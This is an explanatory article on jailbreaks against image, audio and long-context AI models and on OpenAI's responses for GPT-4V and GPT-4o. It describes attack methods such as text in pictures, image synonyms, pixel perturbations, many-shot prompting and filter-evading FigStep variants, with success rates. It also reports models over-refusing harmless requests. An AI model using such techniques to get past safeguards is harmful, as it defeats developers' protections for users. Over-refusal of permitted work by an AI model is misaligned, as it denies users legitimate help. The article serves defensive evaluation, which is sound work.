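# How AI developers responded to image, audio and long-context jailbreaks

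## Images and long prompts as routes around safety training

Companies that build AI chat models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or built it to refuse. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, it accepted only text, so jailbreaks had to be typed. In 2023 OpenAI let users give GPT-4 images, and later models also accepted speech. Over the same years the context window, the amount of text, images or audio a model can take into account at once, grew from several pages to several books. These additions were useful to ordinary users but also gave people new ways to make forbidden requests.

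Developers responded with more training, filters, product restrictions and account bans. Some of these were narrow fixes that stopped a known attack and little else. A general defence also works against variants of that attack, other routes or attackers who adapt to it. Knowing how a model learns to refuse requests helps distinguish the two.

### How a model learns to refuse

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge, uneven body of internet data. In doing so it learns languages, file formats, programming and a lot of other knowledge, some of it dangerous. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a far smaller set of good example answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to predict which answer a person would prefer.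 Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, using examples in which refusal is the preferred answer. Most of the dangerous knowledge from pre-training remains in the model. The more closely a new request resembles those in the training set, the more likely the model is to refuse it. Too much safety training, or crude training, also makes the model refuse harmless requests. These false refusals are the main burden that safeguards place on users.

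### Two reasons why it fails

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) give the standard account of why jailbreaks work. They offer two explanations, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, and used both to design attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

Competing objectives arise because a developer trains one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. These goals usually agree, but an attacker looks for a request on which they conflict, for instance by adding style instructions that leave no room for a refusal. In one test, GPT-4 answered a quarter of the harmful requests with such instructions attached and none when the instructions were reversed. More data does not obviously fix this, since the trade-off is part of the training objective. The reinforcement learning method used to train GPT-4 penalizes drifting too far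 from the original model, so pre-training still influences the model's behavior during safety training.

Mismatched generalization occurs when safety training covers far fewer kinds of input than pre-training, leaving a model with abilities that no refusal example covered. Wei and colleagues showed this with requests written in a common computer encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo could rarely understand the requests and gave harmful answers to 3% of them, while GPT-4 could decode them and gave harmful answers to 34%. GPT-4 was less safe on this test because it was more capable. Image input, audio input and long context windows are new abilities of the same kind, but much broader.

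The two explanations led to strong attacks. For each of 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own safety tests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded against both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. These results do not fully prove the explanations, because the researchers could not see either model's training data, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. Later authors have nonetheless widely adopted the explanations. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) extends both to models that take images, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization with compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model resists individually.

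### The kinds of attack

The simplest image attack is to write the forbidden request, or a known text jailbreak, as visible text in a picture. A filter that checks only the typed part of the message misses it. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), published at the launch of GPT-4's image input, discusses this problem.

Requests are harder to defend against when the text and the picture are each harmless but their combination is harmful. For example, a question about how to use "this" may be innocent or not depending on what the photograph shows. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied such pairs along with pairs in which the picture alone is alarming. In their pilot test, a model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the harmful cue was in the text, but to 53.3% when it was in the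 picture. They then examined 200 failures of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The answer ignored the dangerous element of the picture in 37% of these failures, and in the other 63% it dealt with that element, sometimes naming it, without raising any concern.

In most of these failures, the model's vision was good enough, but the link from what it saw to a refusal was weak. Measurements inside the network support this. At the layers that matter for refusal, harmful words drew about 16% of the attention (the weight a network gives to each part of its input) that went to the text, while harmful parts of the image drew about 3% of the attention that went to the image. The comparison is rough because the two percentages have different bases. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) tested the link more directly by taking the internal signal associated with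 refusing harmful text and adding it while open models processed images. The models refused more unsafe image requests, which suggests that images and text share some of the machinery of refusal, but they also refused more safe ones.

In a pixel-level attack, the attacker alters a picture by amounts too small for a person to notice, using an algorithm that searches for changes that make a harmful answer more likely. Zimmerman (2026) reports in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* that such pictures nearly doubled the number of harmful responses in tests at Florida International University. The tests used BLIP-2, a research model, and we can infer little from them about a large commercial product with filters around it.

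A user can speak a request to a model that takes audio directly. The model may have had little safety training on speech, even if it refuses the same words in writing.

Long prompts allow two further attacks. One, many-shot jailbreaking, fills the prompt with many invented examples, called shots, of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, used hundreds of shots, which larger context windows had only just made possible, and the attack grew stronger as they added more. Competing objectives plausibly explain part of this, since models are useful partly because they pick up patterns from examples in the prompt.

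The other long-prompt attack surrounds a request with filler, which need not be harmful or even relevant. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested which kinds of filler matter by padding AI agents' tasks with random characters, fiction, encyclopedia articles on the task's subject, or descriptions of other tasks. It also scored harmless tasks, which is a sensible control because a model that can no longer follow a very long prompt will fail at harmful tasks as well as harmless ones, and its failure may look like safety.

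In all of these attacks the user is the attacker. Prompt injection is a separate problem in which a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model later processes, and the user is often the victim. NIST separates the two by who controls the input, although it also applies the term "direct prompt injection" to some attacks by users. Defences against third-party instructions depend largely on keeping trusted and untrusted text apart, which does not stop a user who wants the harmful answer.

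### What a developer can do

The most direct response is to collect examples of the new attack, pair them with refusals, and train the model again. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but, as mismatched generalization predicts, the training may not carry over to other kinds of requests. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a model to refuse harmful questions about images and then asked it to mark the location of things in images for harmful purposes. The training barely changed how often the model refused this second type of request. Training on the location requests alone raised refusals of both types, but it also made the model refuse some harmless image questions. Safety training can evidently transfer from one type of request to another but not the other way, and a developer would have trouble predicting the direction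 without testing.

A developer can also change the prompt, usually by adding safety instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the user's message. This takes minutes and needs no retraining, but it works less well with long inputs. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes a test that inserted stretches of old books between the safety instructions and a jailbreak. With little filler, the instructions worked about as well as the better alternatives. With a lot of filler, the model did worse than with no safety instructions. Defences that adjusted the model's internal activations at every position in the text remained effective at all the lengths tested.

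Classifiers are separate models that check the traffic and can block it. Input classifiers check what the user sends, and output classifiers check what the model writes. An exchange classifier checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it, which helps when neither looks bad alone. A probe is a small classifier that runs on the model's internal activations and needs little compute. Wei and colleagues warn that a filter must be about as capable as the model it guards, because it cannot flag an input it cannot decode. NIST adds that a classifier built on a similar language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

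Some evidence suggests that classifiers transfer between media better than refusals do. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a guard model for text, images, video and audio that was trained on three of the four media and tested on the fourth, and reports strong transfer overall. The model's F1 score on audio, which counts both missed harms and false alarms, was about 65% whether or not the training included audio. Leaving text out of the training made the audio results worse, so written examples apparently helped the model classify speech. However, these tests used ordinary data, not inputs designed to fool the guard.

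Developers can also limit what a product accepts or produces, for example by declining to name people in photographs, capping prompt length or refusing to generate certain pictures. These limits don't depend on judging each user's intent, so they also restrict users with good reasons. Finally, companies can monitor use and enforce their rules through accounts. They log activity, look for signs of abuse and suspend accounts, perhaps with identity checks for sensitive uses. Monitoring may lead to action only after a harmful answer has gone out, but it makes attacks that need many attempts harder.

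### How to judge a response

Four questions about scope separate narrow fixes from general defences.

1. Does the response hold against variants of the same attack, such as new typefaces for writing inside a picture?
2. Does it hold against other attacks by the same route, such as a different way of using images?
3. Does it hold on other routes, and does it carry over to later models?
4. Does it hold against attackers who know or can work out what the defence is, and change their method until something gets through?

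To these one has to add the price, in false refusals and in computing. A model that refuses everything passes all four.

Most of the evidence comes from the developers. They practise red teaming, in which staff, outside experts or programs try to make a system misbehave before attackers do. They publish the results in system cards, which report a model's risks, tests and safeguards at release. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts on a fixed set of test prompts that produce the harmful answer.

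An invented example shows how little we can conclude from that figure. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse harmful requests written inside pictures, and has a test set of 200 such pictures with typefaces and layouts that were not in the training data. An outside group then runs four more tests of 200 attempts each.

| Test | What it bears on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful writing in pictures, new typefaces and layouts | Variants | 120 answered (60%) | 4 answered (2%) |
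| Harmless text with a harmless picture, harmful together | Same route | 90 answered (45%) | 86 answered (43%) |
| Harmful typed request inside long filler | Other routes | 50 answered (25%) | 52 answered (26%) |
| Harmful writing in pictures, up to 50 revisions per request | Adapting attackers | 190 answered (95%) | 170 answered (85%) |
| Harmless pictures of menus, signs and homework | False refusals | 4 refused (2%) | 30 refused (15%) |

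The company can truthfully announce that attack success fell from 60% to 2%. This figure measures performance on variants only because the test pictures differed from the training pictures. The results in the other rows could have been good or bad without changing the first row.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using methods tuned to each defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence was a protective prompt that its designers had optimized against earlier jailbreaks, and the tuned attacks got past it in 96% or 98% of cases, depending on the method.

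Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in some settings, full access to the model's internals. They defend this as normal in computer security, where the aim is to find out whether a defence works at all. For a company running a public service, the effort an attack takes also matters. If an attacker needs a thousand attempts that the company can see, the company can close the account after ten. A defence that fails the researchers' test may therefore still stop most people who would misuse the model. It also matters whether the attacker gets one answer or a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The fourth question is therefore partly about how much work an attack takes and how much the attacker gets from it.

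Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 specifically against jailbreaks that ask the model to play a harmful character. In tests by Wei and colleagues, every attack of that type failed, including popular ones that worked on GPT-4. The model also refused a harmless request presented in the same role-play format. For each of the 32 harmful requests, however, at least one other kind of attack succeeded.

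## OpenAI's GPT-4V in 2023: testing and filtering image jailbreaks

On 25 September 2023 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT users could ask questions about images and speak to the chatbot instead of typing, according to The Stack's *OpenAI faces novel jailbreak risks with GPT-4v image service*. The system card of the same date, for GPT-4V (GPT-4 with vision), covers only image input.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022, using the same process as for GPT-4. The pre-training data contained both images and text, so the model learned to interpret pictures early on, but OpenAI's existing examples of refusing illegal requests were in text only. Most of the jailbreak work in the system card was meant to close this gap. OpenAI converted text tests and text training data into pictures, and converted writing in pictures into plain text that an existing filter could check.

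### Early access and red teaming

OpenAI let outsiders use GPT-4V for about six months before the launch. Starting in March 2023, Be My Eyes, which makes tools for blind and low-vision people, used it to describe photographs its users took with their phones. Nearly 200 people took part in the pilot, and by September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. Over three months, OpenAI also gave access to more than a thousand alpha testers, and it analyzed a sample of their traffic from July and August. In that sample, 20% of the prompts asked for a general explanation or description of an image.

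OpenAI learned mainly about ordinary use from these trials. Testers reported that the model invented details, such as an item that was not on a menu. OpenAI also used the traffic to see how often people asked for medical advice, for the names of people in photographs or for help with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The same traffic could have shown how often the new safeguards refused harmless requests, but OpenAI published no such figure.

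Outside experts did the adversarial testing, and OpenAI asked them to look for risks specific to images. OpenAI reports their findings under six headings: scientific proficiency, medical advice, stereotypes and unfounded inferences about people, disinformation, hateful content, and visual vulnerabilities. Jailbreaks have no separate heading, and the example under visual vulnerabilities is a reliability problem rather than a jailbreak. When asked which state to move to based on several flags, the model favored whichever flag came first.

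The findings on hateful content are more relevant to jailbreaks. The model usually refused when a user typed the name of a well-known hate group, but less familiar names and symbols sometimes got through. When shown a picture of a hate figure or group that the user had not named, it sometimes wrote songs or poems praising them. OpenAI added refusals for some obvious cases and acknowledged that others remained. The model refused more reliably in response to words than to pictures, as mismatched generalization would predict.

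The experts did not focus on weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI carried over its assessment of GPT-4 in that area because it judged that image input did not meaningfully change what the model could do there. That may be true of the model's knowledge, but it leaves open whether a user could use a picture to get information that GPT-4 already had and would refuse to give in reply to a typed question.

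### Turning text tests into image tests

OpenAI's measurements came largely from refusal evaluations, which give the model risky inputs and calculate the percentage of outputs that are refusals. Two of its tests examined ways around the text safeguards.

One test used text jailbreaks that people had circulated since the release of ChatGPT. These are typically convoluted chains of reasoning meant to make the model ignore its training. Once a model accepts images, a user can put part of that reasoning into a picture. OpenAI converted what it calls a comprehensive set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots. Because the wording is unchanged, if the model refuses a typed request but answers the screenshot, the weakness must lie in how it handles images.

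The comparison is clean but limited, because every item in the set was already known as text. The set therefore cannot include attacks that depend on what a picture shows rather than on writing in it.

The other test replaces words with what OpenAI calls image synonyms, pictures that each stand for a word, as a photograph of a knife can stand for a violent verb. OpenAI took its GPT-4 tests on subjects such as encouragement of self-harm and erotic or violent material, and replaced words in each example with up to two such pictures. The model has to recognize the pictures, work out the sentence, and refuse it as it would have refused the typed version.

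Image synonyms are closer than screenshots to attacks in which text and a picture are harmless separately but harmful together. But each example was made from a harmful sentence, so the model only has to put the words back. Many real combinations have no original sentence to recover. For example, a picture of power lines and a question about a good place to fly a kite are dangerous together, and the model has to know something about kites and electricity to notice this.

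### Training data made from image synonyms

OpenAI made training data in almost the same way. It started with an existing text-only set of requests for help with illegal acts, which it calls illicit behavior, and expanded the set in four steps. The bicycle example below is invented and milder than OpenAI's own.

1. GPT-4 reads a text-only request and picks the two most harmful short phrases. In "How do I steal a bicycle?" it might pick "steal" and "bicycle".
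2. A picture from the web replaces each phrase. A photograph of bolt cutters might stand for "steal" and a photograph of a bicycle for "bicycle", while the other words stay in typed form.
3. People review the results and discard the poor ones, so that the mixed version still means what the original meant. If the first picture showed a shopping basket, the sentence would become a question about buying a bicycle, and the model would learn to refuse shoppers.
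4. OpenAI varies the system prompt, so that the refusal does not depend on one particular set of instructions.

OpenAI then used the examples in fine-tuning to reinforce refusals. It said it wanted to address prompts whose text and image are each harmless but are harmful in combination. It used examples collected by its red teamers to address a separate problem, unfounded conclusions about people in photographs.

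The method is practical because the text set already covered a range of subjects, GPT-4 did the selection, and people only had to check the output. It also targets the right weakness, the link between what an image shows and whether the model refuses. However, all the examples are sentences with pictures in place of words, which is not how people normally ask about a photograph. Training on them should help with new sentences of the same type, but OpenAI could only find out whether it helps with natural questions about natural photographs by testing such questions. The image-synonym test does not do this, because it uses nearly the same recipe as the training examples.

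### A filter that reads text in images

OpenAI also added a defence outside the model. It ran users' images through optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns pictures of writing into text, and had its text moderation system score the result. It continued to check the typed part of users' messages. A forbidden request written in an image therefore got much the same check as a typed one.

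OpenAI reused several safeguards from earlier products, including its moderation system. In its internal tests, GPT-4V refused forbidden text requests as reliably as the text-only model underneath it. OpenAI's classifiers for monitoring GPT-4 still worked on typed inputs and on outputs, and supported enforcement against users after the fact. OpenAI also reused the system that detected sexually explicit uploads to DALL-E, its image generator. These safeguards let OpenAI concentrate on harmful combinations of text and images, images of people, and pictures containing adversarial text.

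Because the filter is separate from the model, a jailbreak that works on the model may not work on the filter. The filter should handle many variants of the basic attack, since a new background or layout makes no difference as long as the OCR tool can still extract the words. It also improves whenever OpenAI improves its text moderation.

The filter is a good fix for an attack that takes no skill, but on its own it is a narrow one. A photograph of a bicycle contains no words to score, so the filter adds nothing against image synonyms or harmful combinations. It also doesn't help with speech or long typed prompts. Even when a picture does contain text, one system has to extract it and another has to recognize it as harmful, and GPT-4V may understand a picture that one of them cannot handle. Wei and colleagues had argued some months earlier that a filter should be about as capable as the model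 it guards.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

After the additional training, the GPT-4V model itself refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI does not state how many requests it used, how many contained image synonyms, or whether it kept the test examples separate from the training examples.

The remaining 2.8% is about one answer in 36. How much that matters depends on what happens when a user tries again. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who tried 25 times would have about an even chance of getting at least one harmful answer. In practice the chances are not independent, because some requests fail every time and others succeed easily, and a single-attempt rate does not distinguish between them.

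OpenAI had set a target of refusing 100% of the screenshots, and it reports that it did so. The result is for the model combined with the "refusal system" around it, so it doesn't show how many screenshots the model would have refused on its own. It is also unclear what the test contained. In one place OpenAI describes a set of known jailbreaks converted into screenshots, but the caption to the result refers to screenshots of a "text refusal dataset". That could mean forbidden requests with no jailbreak attached, which would be much easier to refuse.

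A perfect score also means less if the set is small, and OpenAI does not say how many screenshots it used. With no failures in 100 screenshots, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, though it would have to be far lower if there were none in several thousand.

The "correct refusal style" rate measures the share of the model's refusals that were concise, not the share of requests it refused. After training, the rate rose from 44.4% to 72.2% for illicit advice and from 7.5% to 50% for unfounded inferences about people. A brief refusal is more pleasant for the user than a lecture, and perhaps less likely to reveal some of the forbidden information, but a higher style rate is very weak evidence that the model resists attacks better.

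The system card also does not report how often the model refused harmless requests, so a reader cannot tell whether the model reached 97.2% by recognizing harmful requests or by refusing more requests with images in general. OpenAI reports no test in which attackers learned how the safeguards worked and adapted to them. The red teamers may have done some of this informally, but the figures all come from fixed test sets. The listed evaluations include no pixel-level attacks either, although OpenAI cites research on them when it introduces image jailbreaks.

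### The test by Chen and colleagues

Outside researchers soon tried published attacks on the model. In *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) assembled 1,445 harmful questions from earlier test sets and papers, covering 11 kinds of forbidden content. Of these, 613 were about planning crimes and only eight were about privacy violations. The team tried 29 text attacks and three visual ones on 11 models, six of which accepted images.

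One visual attack puts the harmful request in a picture as text and keeps the typed message harmless. The other two, VisualAdv and ImageHijacks, alter a picture's pixels. VisualAdv searches for changes that make harmful text in general more likely, and ImageHijacks for changes that make the model begin its answer by agreeing. Both searches require access to a model's internals, which OpenAI does not give to outsiders. Chen and colleagues therefore ran them on MiniGPT4-7B, a small open model, and then used the resulting pictures on all the other models.

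The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta, judged harmful.

| Model | Typed request, no attack | Request written in a picture | VisualAdv | ImageHijacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4-7B | 9.7 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 36.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 17.9 | 25.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 |
| Fuyu | 8.7 | 34.9 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.4 | 14.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| CogVLM | 7.0 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 8.4 |
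| GPT-4V | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Writing the request in a picture made every open model tested less safe and quadrupled Fuyu's rate of harmful answers. On GPT-4V, it succeeded with one question out of 1,445. This supports OpenAI's claim about text in pictures. The test used a larger set of questions than many developers publish, and OpenAI did not choose them.

The pixel-level pictures worked well on the model the researchers made them for but barely worked on others. On Fuyu, they did worse than no attack. But these results are weak evidence that GPT-4V could resist pixel-level attacks in general. Chen and colleagues point out that both methods leave the harmful question in the typed message, where GPT-4V could detect it directly. Also, testing GPT-4V with a picture built for MiniGPT4-7B shows only whether that attack transfers. Someone with access to GPT-4V's internals might have found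 pictures that worked.

On a text-only version of GPT-4, the most successful of the 27 hand-written text jailbreaks got harmful answers 5.1% of the time, and an automatically generated string of characters did so 2.4% of the time. In this collection of attacks, images worked at least as well as text against OpenAI's models.

These low figures partly reflect the choice of judge. Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o*, scored the same answers in four ways and found Llama Guard very strict about what it counted as a successful jailbreak. On a public set of requests written in pictures, it flagged between 0 and 2% of GPT-4V's answers in each of ten categories, while GPT-4o, which Ying and colleagues considered the most accurate judge, flagged between 2 and 16%. Chen and colleagues also used a much looser measure, which counts any answer without a standard refusal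 phrase as a success for the attacker. By that measure, GPT-4V failed on about 9% of the requests, whether they were typed or written in a picture. The true success rate is therefore uncertain, but putting the requests in pictures does not seem to have helped the attacker.

Chen and colleagues presented their work at a 2024 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. None of their visual attacks were tailored to OpenAI's safeguards. *FigStep* (2023), which introduced the attack that uses writing in pictures, reports that the original attack succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4V when each was tried ten times, and that a later version got past the text-reading filter and succeeded on 70%.

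The filter therefore worked well against the plain attack but badly against people who knew about the filter. It still had some use, because the plain attack is what a casual user would think of. It did little more than add a step for a determined attacker.

### Known attacks or pictures in general

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiTrust*, modeled one of their tests on OpenAI's screenshot test and found that GPT-4V and Claude 3 refused far more often than most of the 19 other models. In the simplest of three further tests, GPT-4V refused all 100 harmful requests shown as text in images. On 200 examples of the *FigStep* attack, it refused 74.5% and gave harmful answers to 11.5%. On 168 examples from a set that combines generated images with text, it refused 51.8% and gave harmful answers to 34.5%.

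The fall from 100% to about 52% suggests a narrow fix, but some of it comes from the questions. Ying and colleagues used a version of the third set and noted that its questions on law, finance and health were often not very harmful, so almost any helpful reply counted as a failure. By their preferred measure, GPT-4V "failed" on more than 94% of the questions in these categories, compared with about 6% for hate speech and fraud and 13% for physical harm.

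Ying and colleagues also found that, for several categories, GPT-4V was safer under attack than without one. On the *FigStep* set, it gave harmful answers to 40% of requests about illegal activities when they were typed, but only 6% when the same requests came as pictures. For adult content, the figures were 52% and 8%. They suspect that OpenAI had added defences against these particular published attacks. If so, the good results on those sets would be weak evidence of how well GPT-4V resisted unpublished attacks.

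I think a result from Zhang and colleagues points to a broader explanation for at least part of the effect. They asked models to continue 80 sentences that tend to lead to toxic text. GPT-4V refused 26% of the time with text alone and 99% of the time when they attached an unrelated picture. The picture contained no writing and no known image attack, so neither the OCR filter nor a detector for published attacks would explain the increase. Perhaps the additional training had made the model more likely to refuse whenever a worrying text came with an image. This would protect against more than one image attack, but crudely, since the picture had no bearing on whether the request was harmful.

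The next model, GPT-4o, lost some of the protection. Ying and colleagues and *MMDT* (2025) both found that images could draw harmful answers from GPT-4o more easily than from GPT-4V.

### Harmless text with a harmless picture

The image-synonym data was meant for requests whose parts are harmless on their own. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) describes an independent test of such requests. The researchers paired everyday pictures with ordinary questions that become dangerous, illegal or offensive in combination, on subjects such as flying kites near power lines. They tested 15 models on 167 of these pairs and had people judge the answers.

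GPT-4V did best, but only 53% of its answers were safe, compared with a median of 24% for the other models. Most of the gap between 53% and the 97.2% in OpenAI's report probably comes from the type of request. OpenAI measured refusals of requests for illicit advice, while these pairs also cover accidents, religion, privacy and misunderstandings, and many come from a user who means no harm. A safe answer to the question about kites is a warning, which refusal training does not teach. The two results are compatible, but the higher one is weak evidence of how safely GPT-4V handles combinations of images and text in general.

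The researchers reached GPT-4V through Microsoft's Azure service, whose content filters rated about 95% of the inputs safe. That rating is correct for a filter that checks pictures and questions separately, because the researchers had chosen each one to be harmless by itself.

GPT-4V ranked first for safety, so the image-synonym training may have helped, but we cannot separate its effect from the rest of OpenAI's training or from the model's greater ability. At best, it was a partial defence against the attacks OpenAI designed it to stop. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* also reports that GPT-4V often refused without offering useful advice. Gemini 1.5 and the open model LLaVA-34B were less safe but more often gave answers that were both safe and helpful.

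### The cost in false refusals

*MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models refuse harmless questions about images that might look alarming, which OpenAI had left out. Its 300 questions included one about a zoo exhibit with a model dinosaur and one about a poster against domestic violence. Human judges found that GPT-4V refused 2% of the questions. Claude 3 Opus, tested through the same kind of developer access, refused 31%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also tested that way, refused 35%.

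This is good evidence that GPT-4V did not achieve its safety figures by refusing anything with a picture. Its caution in the toxic-text test did not carry over to harmless questions of this type. Li and colleagues take the low refusal rates of OpenAI's models on harmless questions as a sign that these models identified harmful requests more precisely. They also made harmful versions of their questions and found that models that refused more of those tended to refuse more harmless questions, though they warn that the harmful versions are too limited to serve as a safety test on their own.

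The *MOSSBench* result may not apply to everyone who used GPT-4V in ChatGPT, because Li and colleagues did not test GPT-4V's web version. They found that the public web versions of Claude and Gemini refused much more than the versions for developers. Their questions also do not address the risk that the OCR filter might block harmless documents because of the words in them. For example, a student might photograph a history worksheet about a massacre, or a moderator might upload an abusive message to ask for advice, and the filter may rate the text as harmful when it is taken out of context. About 30% of the *MOSSBench* images contained some writing, which gives only limited reassurance about this risk.

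In tests of more recent models, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found that most wrongly refused fewer than 5% of safe questions given as text, but between 10 and 60% of the same questions given as images of text. Those refusals came from the models themselves, not from an OCR filter like OpenAI's. OpenAI's system card doesn't report how often its filter wrongly refuses safe requests or how much computing it takes to scan the images.

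## Voice and image safeguards in later models, 2024 to 2026

When ChatGPT added voice conversations in 2023, separate software converted the user's speech to text before the chat model received it, so the existing text safeguards still applied. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 8, 2024) describes a single neural network that accepts text, audio, images and video and can reply in speech, in about a third of a second on average. With this design, a spoken request could reach the model without first being converted to text.

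More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. The first ten tested single exchanges in text and audio on an early version. Later groups held longer conversations and added images, and the last group used the voice mode in the iPhone app. OpenAI turned their findings into fixed tests and, in some cases, into synthetic training data.

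### Do refusals carry over to speech?

OpenAI's main safety test for GPT-4o's speech converted its existing text tests to audio, much as it had put text prompts into screenshots to test GPT-4V. A speech synthesizer called Voice Engine read the tests aloud to the model, and OpenAI scored a transcript of the spoken answer. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in speech, and avoided false refusals 81% of the time in text and 82% in speech.

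OpenAI concludes that the refusals it had trained in text carried over well to audio, and these figures support that. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 5% in text to 7% in audio, but OpenAI does not give the number of test items, so the difference may be noise. The gap is much smaller than mismatched generalization might have led one to expect, plausibly because OpenAI trained the same network on text and speech together. The rate of false refusals is more striking, at nearly one in five in both media, although the test presumably concentrates on borderline requests that ordinary users seldom make.

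A synthetic voice reads clearly and evenly, though, and OpenAI acknowledges that such a test leaves out intonation, background noise and people talking over one another. Staff and red teamers saw anecdotal signs that the model became less safe when the recording was poor, noisy or full of echoes, and when someone interrupted it. OpenAI said fixes were still in development. The 93% therefore comes from the conditions in which refusals were most likely to carry over. OpenAI did properly test variation between speakers, using 27 English voice samples from speakers from many countries, and found no overall difference in safety behavior.

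Ying and colleagues also had harmful requests read aloud to GPT-4o, and none of the plain requests succeeded. Text jailbreaks optimized by automated tools worked when typed but failed when spoken. One of the tools produces strings of characters that nobody could pronounce, so reading them aloud probably destroys the attack. The results do not establish how the model would handle attacks designed for sound, so the researchers went too far in taking them as a sign that it was safe enough in audio.

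### A text filter for speech

OpenAI ran its existing moderation classifier on transcripts of both the user's and the model's speech, and blocked answers in certain high-severity categories. For erotic and violent content, it could block the answer based on the request alone, because OpenAI thought such material might be more evocative or harmful when spoken.

Transcribing audio, like running OCR on images, lets developers check the input with an existing text filter, but the filter misses whatever the conversion loses. A transcript omits tone of voice, background sounds, music and the speaker's identity. The loss is usually smaller than with images, because most of the meaning of a spoken request is in its words.

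The transcription can also be wrong. GPT-4o processes the sound directly, so it may correctly interpret a mumbled phrase that the transcription software gets wrong, leaving the filter to check the wrong text. Exploiting this would require GPT-4o to recognize speech better than the transcription software does, the same gap in ability that Wei and colleagues had warned about for filters in general.

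### Holding the model to approved voices

A model that can imitate any voice could help a fraudster impersonate someone, and in testing GPT-4o occasionally began imitating the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI trained the model only on answers in preset voices, which it had made with actors. It then added an output classifier that compares the model's voice with the chosen preset and ends the conversation if they do not match. The classifier has to run while the model is speaking because the user hears each word almost as soon as the model produces it.

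In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 96% in English and 95% in other languages. Precision depends on how common real deviations are, so these figures don't show how many harmless conversations the classifier would cut off in everyday use. If half the test clips were bad, for example, 96% precision with no misses would mean that the classifier also stopped about 4% of the good clips. At that rate, if only one real conversation in a thousand went wrong, it would cut off about 40 harmless conversations for every bad one. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI doesn't publish the mix of its test set. OpenAI does concede that it disconnected more non-English conversations than necessary.

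The voice classifier examines only the model's audio output, so it should stop many attacks it was not designed for, including new ways of wording or disguising a request for someone else's voice. However, it protects against only one harm, and OpenAI reports no test in which attackers adapted to it.

OpenAI trained its model to refuse requests to identify a speaker by voice. Correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one, and correct answers to permitted requests, such as naming the source of a famous quotation, rose from 70% to 83%. Because both rates improved, the training did not simply make the model refuse more often. The released version still failed to answer about one in six permitted requests correctly.

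OpenAI also used cruder restrictions. It built filters to block music in the output and, for the limited first release of the voice mode, told the model not to sing at all. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) reports that GPT-4o got almost nothing right on some standard audio tasks that other models performed well. It often answered with a stock apology, for example when asked to name the genre of a piece of music. The researchers connect these refusals with OpenAI's additional safety training and its output classifiers. Naming a genre doesn't infringe copyright, so restrictions meant to stop the model from reproducing music or drawing conclusions about people seem to have also blocked tasks that only resemble those.

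### Image tests from GPT-4o to GPT-6

The GPT-4o card covers images in a footnote, where OpenAI writes that it tested vision, updated its safeguards and found no risks beyond those in the GPT-4 and GPT-4V cards. That is hard to reconcile with the outside tests in which images drew harmful answers from GPT-4o more easily than from GPT-4V. The December 2024 card for o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, was more informative. It included a test of combined text and images that also counted false refusals, and o1 wrongly refused less often than GPT-4o.

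In July 2025, with the release of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI introduced the image test that it still used in 2026. The test measures how often a model responds safely to forbidden requests that combine text and images. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores for four models in six categories: hate, extremism, illicit content, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content. The table gives the lowest and highest category scores for each model.

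| Model | Release | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | September 2023 | Text jailbreaks as screenshots | 100% refused, with the surrounding safeguards on |
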